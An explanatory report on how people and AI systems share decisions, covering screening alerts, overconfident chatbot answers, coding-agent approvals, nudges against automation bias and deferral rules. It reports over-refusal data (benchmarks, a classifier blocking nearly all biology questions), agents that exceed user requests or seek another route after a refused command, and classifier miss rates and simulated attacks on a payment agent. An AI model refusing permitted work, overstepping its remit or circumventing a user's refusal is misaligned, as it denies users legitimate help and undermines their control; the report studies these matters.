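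Older programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists to look at again show what too many false alarms can do. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared results at American clinics before and after some of them adopted such a program. Radiologists using it recalled 12.8% of women without cancer for further tests, up from 9.8%, and the rate of biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers they found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance. A larger study by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found no benefit on any measure. Both studies concern programs that predate modern deep learning, so their results are a poor guide to current programs.

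People may also abandon a tool for reasons that have little to do with false alarms. The Moth blog post *An AI Stethoscope Found 3.5 Times More Heart Disease* describes a British trial of stethoscopes with AI software. About 70% of the practices stopped using the device or rarely used it, which one of the trial's leaders blamed on the extra steps and poor connection to patients' records. Two thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it, but one real case in three alerts is a good rate for screening.

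### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal, when a language model refuses a safe request, is a kind of false alarm. Researchers test for it with requests that look dangerous but are safe, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The best-known early test, XSTest, contains 250 such prompts written by hand. OR-Bench-Hard contains about 1,320 that a language model rewrote, according to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026).

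*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on these and other prompts in August 2026.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Share refused, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250, written by hand | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | About 1,320, rewritten by a model | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187, checked by people | 15.2% to 45.2% |

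Current models have nearly solved the first test but still refuse many prompts in the other two. These refusal rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because researchers chose prompts that look dangerous. The refusals also may not come from the model. For Claude Opus 5, most refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from a separate safety classifier, a program that screens conversations and can block them.

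Developers can move the threshold with a few written instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without the standing instructions it uses on its consumer site. With them, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and the share of harmless requests that it refused rose from 0% to 0.34%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the instructions would cause about 70 needless refusals for every harmful answer they prevented. The true number is probably lower, because the harmless test prompts all concern sensitive subjects. Even 70 would be acceptable if the harm prevented were a serious attack, but too many if the model were only withholding facts that anyone can look up.

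In some fields, over-refusal is much more common. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign prompts, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused almost nothing in the standard version of the test, including the borderline prompts, all of which Opus 4.7 refused. A low refusal rate may mean that a model is good at recognising harmless requests, or only that it answers everything.

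Anthropic has since deliberately set a threshold this low. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic judged that helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

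In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of blocked biology conversations by about 85%. The company checked that the new version still generally blocks harmful requests, but it doesn't report how many harmful requests either version misses. So we can't tell how much of the drop came from the classifier getting better at separating harmful from harmless questions, and how much came from Anthropic raising the threshold for blocking.

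The change in Claude Sonnet 5 looks more like a simple shift in the threshold for refusing. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

Models now rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. This measure counts only responses that contain no substantive information, so it excludes answers that needlessly send the user to a doctor.

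As with an alert, whether a referral is needless depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary appointment. If missing a serious illness is as bad as 200 unnecessary appointments, a chatbot should recommend a doctor whenever the chance of serious illness is above about 0.5%. Its advice could be right even if nearly all the people it sent were healthy. But if it recommends a doctor to everyone, its advice no longer helps users tell an urgent symptom from a trivial one.

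### Answers that sound surer than they are

A model can also be too confident, giving a doubtful answer in the same fluent style as a certain one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested what users infer from the wording. They showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the models' own confidence from the probabilities the models assign to their words, which chatbot users don't normally see.

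To compare people with the models, the researchers took every pair of a right and a wrong answer and counted how often the right one got the higher confidence, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs. Participants, who saw only the standard explanations, were more confident in the right answer in 59% to 60% of pairs. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

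In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence followed these words closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made people no better at recognising right answers. Users who take length as a sign of knowledge are therefore likely to trust long answers too much.

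The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at judging the models' accuracy, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, so an accurate warning would have helped only if they could have looked the answer up or asked an expert.

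The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones can have the same problem. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, from January 2026, found that ChatGPT-5 answered most questions correctly, but its stated confidence had no significant correlation with whether it was right. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a study of earlier models, stated confidence was above 80% whether the answer was right or wrong. The models' internal probabilities were again a better guide to whether an answer was right.

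Good calibration alone would not tell users which answers to check. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish calibration from the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which fifth of the answers is wrong. Adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer has the same defect, because it lowers people's trust in right and wrong answers alike.

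Steyvers and Peters suggest that models seldom express doubt because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer confident answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model doesn't know the answers to 100 questions but has a one-in-four chance of guessing each correctly, it will earn about 25 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

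They propose that each test should state how confident a model must be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to gain from answering if

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The 100 guesses would then lose 200 points.

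The argument shows what a model that maximises its test score would do, but not how much public tests influence training. Developers can reward honesty in training however the tests are scored. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this by rewarding models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The size of the reward again sets a threshold, because if it is too large, the model will also abstain from questions it could answer.

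Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used fine-tuning to improve both models' calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But learning to rate single answers didn't reliably make a model better at judging which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, so it needed training on both tasks.

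### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent that asks before every action produces many false alarms, because most of its actions are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

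As with medical alerts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9%. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor plant a clearly dangerous command in coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

The human testers stopped the dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier let through, so giving both a veto would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

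The testers may have been less careful than developers would be with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since long uninterrupted sessions make its agent more useful. However, other evidence suggests that many developers stop checking altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that asks for no permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps in which agents handled files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

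In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with the classifier for most individual and team subscribers. The agent may read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since developers can undo such edits. For riskier actions, a quick first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage examines only what was flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

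Anthropic's earlier post gives the error rates of each stage. The last column below assumes that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Blocked actions that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The company writes that the classifier is worse than careful human review, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

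Replacing or removing approval requests helps only if someone still sees the important ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on an agent that makes payments, assuming that users get less careful with each request. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, 31% of the attacks succeeded, most of them through actions that needed no approval. An attacker could also split a large payment into small ones unless the system limited their total.

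Permission to act also doesn't guarantee that an agent is doing what the user wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the users had asked. Agents may also look for another way to do something after the user refuses a command. This is useful if the user objected only to that command, but not if the user objected to what it was meant to achieve.

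### When to act and when to ask

We can work out how sure an agent should be before it acts without asking. Let a be the AI's chance of being right, h the person's chance of being right, c the cost of asking and E the cost of an error. The expected costs are

acting: (1 − a) × E

asking: c + (1 − h) × E

Acting is cheaper when

a > h − c ÷ E

Suppose a question takes two minutes of a person's time, and an error takes 60 minutes to repair. If the person is always right, the AI should act without asking only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 2 ÷ 60, or 96.7%. If the person is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls to 93.7%.

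| Error | Cost of the error | Bar if the person is always right | Bar if the person is right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a file from a backup | 5 minutes | 60% | 57% |
| Ordinary repair | 60 minutes | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Irreversible loss of 100 hours' work | 6,000 minutes | 99.97% | 96.97% |

Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison in their proposal. A bar of 96.7% corresponds to a test that awards one point for a right answer and deducts 29 for a wrong one.

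When an error can't be undone, the bar for acting without asking rises close to the person's own accuracy. An agent can lower it by first making the action reversible, for instance by copying a file before deleting it. In the table, a backup lowers the bar from 99.97% to 60%, so the agent asks the person many fewer questions.

If the person's answer simply replaces the AI's, the bar for acting without asking never rises above the person's accuracy, however harmful an error would be. Under that assumption, an AI that is right 98% of the time should delete irreplaceable data without consulting someone who is right 97% of the time. In practice, the person usually sees the AI's proposed action and can stop it, and wrongly stopping a deletion does much less harm than wrongly allowing one. If we ignore the small harm of wrongly stopping an action, asking, like checking advice, is worthwhile when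 the harm it prevents on average outweighs the time it takes.

Suppose one action in 1,000 would destroy 100 hours of work. A person who stops 90% of such actions saves an average of 5.4 minutes per approval request, which justifies a two-minute interruption. One who stops 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, saves only 0.8 minutes, which doesn't. People also seem to get less careful with each request, so every unnecessary question makes the next one less useful. An agent that ignores this effect and counts only the two minutes will ask too often.

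The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the AI's chance of being right. Suppose an agent puts its chance at 98% but is right only 90% of the time. Over 100 cases, it would act without asking and cause 600 minutes of repairs, while asking a person who is always right would have taken 200 minutes. An agent that estimates 90% but is right 99% of the time makes the opposite mistake, spending 200 minutes on questions to avoid 60 minutes of repairs. Lowering the confidence the second agent needs before acting would help, but correcting its estimates would also help when the time needed for questions or repairs changes.

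An AI could instead learn from experience when a question is worth asking. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot learned to request help when a person was likely to improve the result. In simulation, it did better than a robot that asked whenever a measurement passed a fixed threshold. In a small study with mostly inexperienced users, it also explored better and reduced the supervisors' workload. But users trusted the fixed-threshold robot slightly more, probably because it asked at moments they could understand, such as when it had stopped moving.

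## Do changes in procedure or display help?

Even if an AI asks for help at the right moment, the person still has to judge its proposal well. Organisations can try to improve that judgment by changing what people see, when they see it, or how they prepare.

Any change in procedure or display can affect how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and were right 82.6% of the time with it and 70.8% without it. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when only the model was right, and gave up their own right answer 35.4% of the time when the model was wrong.

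Suppose a general warning about AI errors lowered these rates to 50% and 23%. The physicians would be more sceptical, making fewer over-reliance errors but more under-reliance errors. Their d′ would stay at about 0.74, so they would be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Explanations

An explanation should let people see where the AI's reasoning goes wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases or a short argument.

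On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with explanations of the AI's answer. So the pairs did better than either alone, but the explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

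The logic questions show why an explanation can mislead. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. If someone can argue plausibly for a wrong answer, a plausible argument is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

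Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. A lawyer can check an AI's answer about a company's liability in a minute if it quotes the clause that limits it, but a radiologist who is told why a scan looks like cancer still has to read the scan.

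A newer experiment found a large benefit from one kind of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The table's last two columns give ranges where the researchers counted right and wrong explanations separately.

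| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 alone | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Right diagnosis accepted | Wrong diagnosis accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

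Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's errors, and it does when compared with the list of five diagnoses. But compared with radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, those who saw the reasoning accepted about as many of the wrong diagnoses and more of the right ones.

The radiologists also may not have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave one diagnosis. An analysis that allowed for this difference still favored step-by-step reasoning. The advantage was not significant among patients for whom all three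 outputs were right or all three were wrong, but this comparison left out cases where the format could matter most. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### The case for another answer

An AI can also present the evidence for more than one answer, so that people consider alternatives. The list of five diagnoses was supposed to do this, but radiologists who saw it accepted a wrong first diagnosis more often than any other group. For three of the seven patients whose first listed diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of other diagnoses.

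When a question has only two possible answers, a display can include both. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that made a beer review look positive and those that made it look negative. People followed the AI's mistakes less than when they saw only the evidence for its answer, but they also benefited less when it was right.

The researchers then tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure. The AI was wrong about seven of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, and about one of the other 25. As intended, participants agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

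### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own view first should be less anchored on the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Its 199 online participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

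In the forcing designs, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The first two rows below are for meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
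| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people using the forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

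The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing significantly improved performance when the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Schlicker and colleagues tested doctors with a failing AI, and making their own judgment first didn't help them either.

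*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders directly. Seventy clinicians worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw GPT-4's opinion first, while the other answered first and could then revise. The system could also show where its opinion and the clinician's agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

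The order made no significant difference to the total score (85% with the AI first, 82% with the clinician first). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87% (the often-quoted 90% is its median). Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

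Asking the clinician to answer first also influenced the AI. Clinicians pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI was instructed to disregard them while forming its own opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, however, the AI's opinion included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An AI that repeats a clinician's diagnoses is less likely to correct them. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI record its opinion before it receives the clinician's.

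The whole procedure may matter more than the order. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians with ordinary GPT-4 scored a median of only 76%. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the improvement, since the AI alone did about as well in both trials. They also showed participants how to paste in the whole case. But only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience could explain part of the difference.

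An AI can even withhold its answer completely. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from a British behavioural research company, gave 3,793 adults problems designed to trigger common biases. One group had to consult an AI that gave ordinary advice, and another had to consult one that only encouraged reflection.

In one problem, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and were then offered a better room for free. They should have ignored what they had already paid. Without AI, a larger payment raised the share who kept their original booking by 29 percentage points. Ordinary AI advice reduced this effect to 16 points, while the reflective AI did not reduce it significantly. Only 65% of people assigned to the reflective AI finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, so the people who finished may have differed between the groups.

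Giving no answer helps when the answer would have been bad. In a problem about magazine subscriptions, the ordinary AI's confused advice made people more susceptible to a misleading option.

### Warnings about particular cases

A warning can show people which recommendations to check most carefully. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

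Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) were to rate their confidence in each recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

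Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or large. The effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure can't be separated, because the same physicians saw both.

The traffic light may work less well on errors that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, so the three models may have been able to produce the right answers and detect the errors easily. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would rate its own recommendations, and the other two models might make the same mistakes, as the findings by Shi and colleagues suggest.

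An error that the light misses could then do more harm than it would without the light. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and doctors without the light accept 40 of them. With the light, they accept 20% of the errors marked red but 60% of the others, because a green or orange light reassures them. If the light turns red for 80 of the errors, they accept 28 in total. If it turns red for only 30, they accept 48, more than the 40 they accept without it. In this example, the light reduces over-reliance only if it turns red for more than half of the errors.

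False warnings could also lead doctors to reject correct advice. The trial had no group that received deliberately wrong warnings, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be.

The study also doesn't show whether the physicians did as well as AI alone. Someone who copied ChatGPT's recommendations would have done badly, but only because the researchers had introduced errors into half of them. It would be fairer to compare the physicians' diagnoses with those the three rating models would have made themselves. If these models can reliably detect a wrong diagnosis, they may also be able to produce the right one, and showing it to physicians might help them more than a red light.

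### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors in the work that people review so that reviewers see errors more often. Airports already do this with baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes systems that insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn whether they caught them, and the results provide a record of their performance.

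The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggest that planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays on which students learned whether they had answered correctly. For half the students, these came in one block in which every second display contained a T. For the rest, they were scattered through the task and all contained a T. Both groups then missed fewer of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. So students had become better at telling displays with a T from those without, instead of just reporting more targets.

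When students searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling that letter, but didn't inspect more items. Seeing targets more often seemed to matter more than the feedback.

This makes the method harder to use with AI. An organisation may know what a gun looks like in an X-ray without knowing what mistakes the next model will make. If it plants only invented citations in legal drafts, its lawyers may get better at finding those but not at noticing a missing clause. Planting 50 extra items for every 250 real ones also means reviewers must check 20% more items.

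Even when reviewers notice an error, they may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI's rating was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). They had rated the videos themselves, so keeping their own rating could be the right response to a bad suggestion. But when a reviewer is approving an AI's draft, noticing an error helps only if the reviewer corrects it.

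### Training

Training people about AI errors has weaker support than any of these remedies. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the time of a decision improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that physicians in the 2025 trial from Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so this result doesn't prove the course was useless.

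Good advice may not teach people to make better decisions on their own either. After the AI sessions, BIT gave participants new problems involving two of the same biases, to solve without AI. Those who had used the AI did no better than the others. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that researchers have done little to evaluate the risks of AI use at that stage of training.

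### Less trust or better judgment?

In these experiments, explanations that only argued for the AI's answer mostly made people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. Opposing evidence generally made them accept less of both. Forcing people to think also lowered acceptance of both, but it had a larger effect on wrong advice. In the experiment with meals, it reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and of right ones by about 5. People therefore became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but their accuracy hardly improved because right suggestions were three times as common.

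With a more accurate AI, forcing could make people less accurate. In that experiment, it raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, forcing would help only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would reduce overall accuracy by nearly four points. This is a rough estimate, and people would probably respond differently to a better AI. An organisation might still choose forcing if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

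Showing people evidence they can check quickly, or warnings that are usually correct, is more promising because it gives them new information about whether a particular answer is right. The 7.6-point gain fits this, but the published summary doesn't show how much of it came from the flawed cases. Planted errors also helped people tell right from wrong in the letter searches, though only for targets like the planted ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists mainly by leading them to accept more correct diagnoses, which is useful when the AI is accurate but doesn't protect against its mistakes.

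## Which cases should go to the AI, which to a person and which to both?

All of these procedures still require a person to judge the AI's advice on every case. An organisation can avoid much of that work through assignment, which means setting a rule in advance for which cases go to the AI, which to a person and which to both. When a case goes to only one of them, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI's advice on it.

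Suppose an AI and a person could each handle 100 cases, of which 70 are easy and 30 are hard.

| | 70 easy cases | 30 hard cases | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Person alone | 82% | 75% | 79.9 |
| AI takes the easy cases, person the hard ones | 95% | 75% | 89.0 |

The assignment beats both members, and the person handles 70% fewer cases. Its advantage over the AI alone is

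gain = share of cases passed to the person × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

which here is 30% × 15 points, or 4.5 points. So there must be some kind of case on which the person is better, and a way to recognise it before anyone knows the right answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, so most of the useful evidence is newer.

### Choosing the cases

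The simplest rule is a confidence cut-off. The AI decides cases where its confidence is above a set level and passes the rest to a person. To set the level, an organisation needs to know how accurate the person is on the cases below it. It also needs an AI whose confidence rises and falls with its accuracy.

A confidence cut-off can't distinguish between cases in which the AI is equally confident. Suppose the AI is 60% confident in each of 30 hard cases, while the person is right on 95% of one half and 55% of the other. The cut-off sends all 30 to the person, giving 89 right answers across the hard and easier cases combined. Sending the person only the half they are better at would raise the total to 89.75 and halve their work.

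Learning to defer is a set of methods for finding such cases. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020. Developers train the system on people's past answers as well as on the right answers. In simplified form, the training looks for the AI and the rule that minimise the average of

(1 − d) × cost of the AI's error + d × (cost of the person's error + cost of the person's time)

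Here d is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI decides it, and the error term is 0 when the answer is right. The AI's mistakes on cases that go to the person don't count, so training can concentrate on the cases the AI decides. Developers can also leave an existing AI unchanged and train only the rule for passing cases on, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) calls the "post-hoc" approach. In both versions, a case should go to the person only if their extra accuracy is worth their time, which is also the rule for when an agent should ask.

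These methods need much more information about the person than a cut-off does. Few workplaces meet all four assumptions behind the analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026): the training cases have recorded expert answers, the experts don't change their behavior, the mix of cases stays the same, and the experts are always available.

Records of unaided answers can also be a misleading guide to how accurate people will be when they see something from the AI. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the expected accuracy based on such records was 61% for statements the AI rated as probably false. When people saw a signal from the AI, they judged 73% of those statements correctly.

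A person who can't take every difficult case should get the ones where their advantage over the AI is largest, which are not necessarily the ones where the AI is least sure. In the example with two kinds of hard case, a person with time for 15 of the 30 brings the total to 89.75 if they get the 15 where their advantage is largest, but to 86.75 on average if the system picks 15 at random. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a method by Alves and colleagues (2024) that divides cases among several experts using each expert's estimated errors and workload limit.

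*To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with experts who have a queue of cases. The longer the queue, the greater the downside of sending an expert another case, so the AI should keep some cases on a busy day that it would pass on when the expert is free. The system has to learn this rule from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for the cases it passed on.

Even with complete records, finding the best rule is computationally infeasible in general, according to a proof by De Toni and colleagues that Campagner and colleagues cite. The choice is easy if we already know each member's chance of being right on every case. It becomes hard when developers have to train the AI and the rule together, because the best AI depends on which cases it handles, and which cases it should handle depends on the AI. There are about 10³⁰ ways to split 100 training cases between a person and an AI. Developers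 can still find a good rule, but they can't count on finding the best one quickly.

### Mammograms sorted by risk

Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a large Swedish trial called MASAI, an AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram for half of the women, chosen at random. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

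An AI program gave each of these women's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total, so the AI never cleared a mammogram by itself. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them.

The table combines two reports from the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) covers detection and workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) covers the cancers that screening missed. The counts of missed cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

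| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, and false alarms barely increased. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI sorting the mammograms and how much came from its marks on them. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether the two together did better than either alone (synergy).

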